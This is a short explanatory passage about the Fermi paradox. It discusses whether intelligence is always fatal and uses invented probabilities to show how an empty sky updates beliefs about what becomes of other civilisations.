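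Astronomers could support the idea that intelligence is always fatal by finding ruins, such as an abandoned shell that still glowed. But a glowing shell wouldn't show whether its builders were dead, since it would absorb and radiate starlight either way. Human survival would be better evidence against the idea, because intelligence could hardly always be fatal if humanity settled many stars and lasted for millions of years.

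The simplest explanation for the silence is that no other civilisation has appeared close enough, or early enough, for us to see it. Each failed search makes this slightly more likely, though a single confirmed detection would refute it. This explanation also affects how much we can infer about our own future from the silence.

The rarer other civilisations are, the less an empty sky can tell people on Earth about what happens to those that go through the transition. To use invented figures again, someone might think it equally likely that such civilisations usually expand visibly, or that they usually go quiet or die. If older civilisations are common, with only a 10% chance that none are within view, silence should lower the probability that they usually expand visibly from 50% to 9%. If there is a 90% chance that none are within view, that probability should fall only to 47%, because silence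 would be expected in any case.
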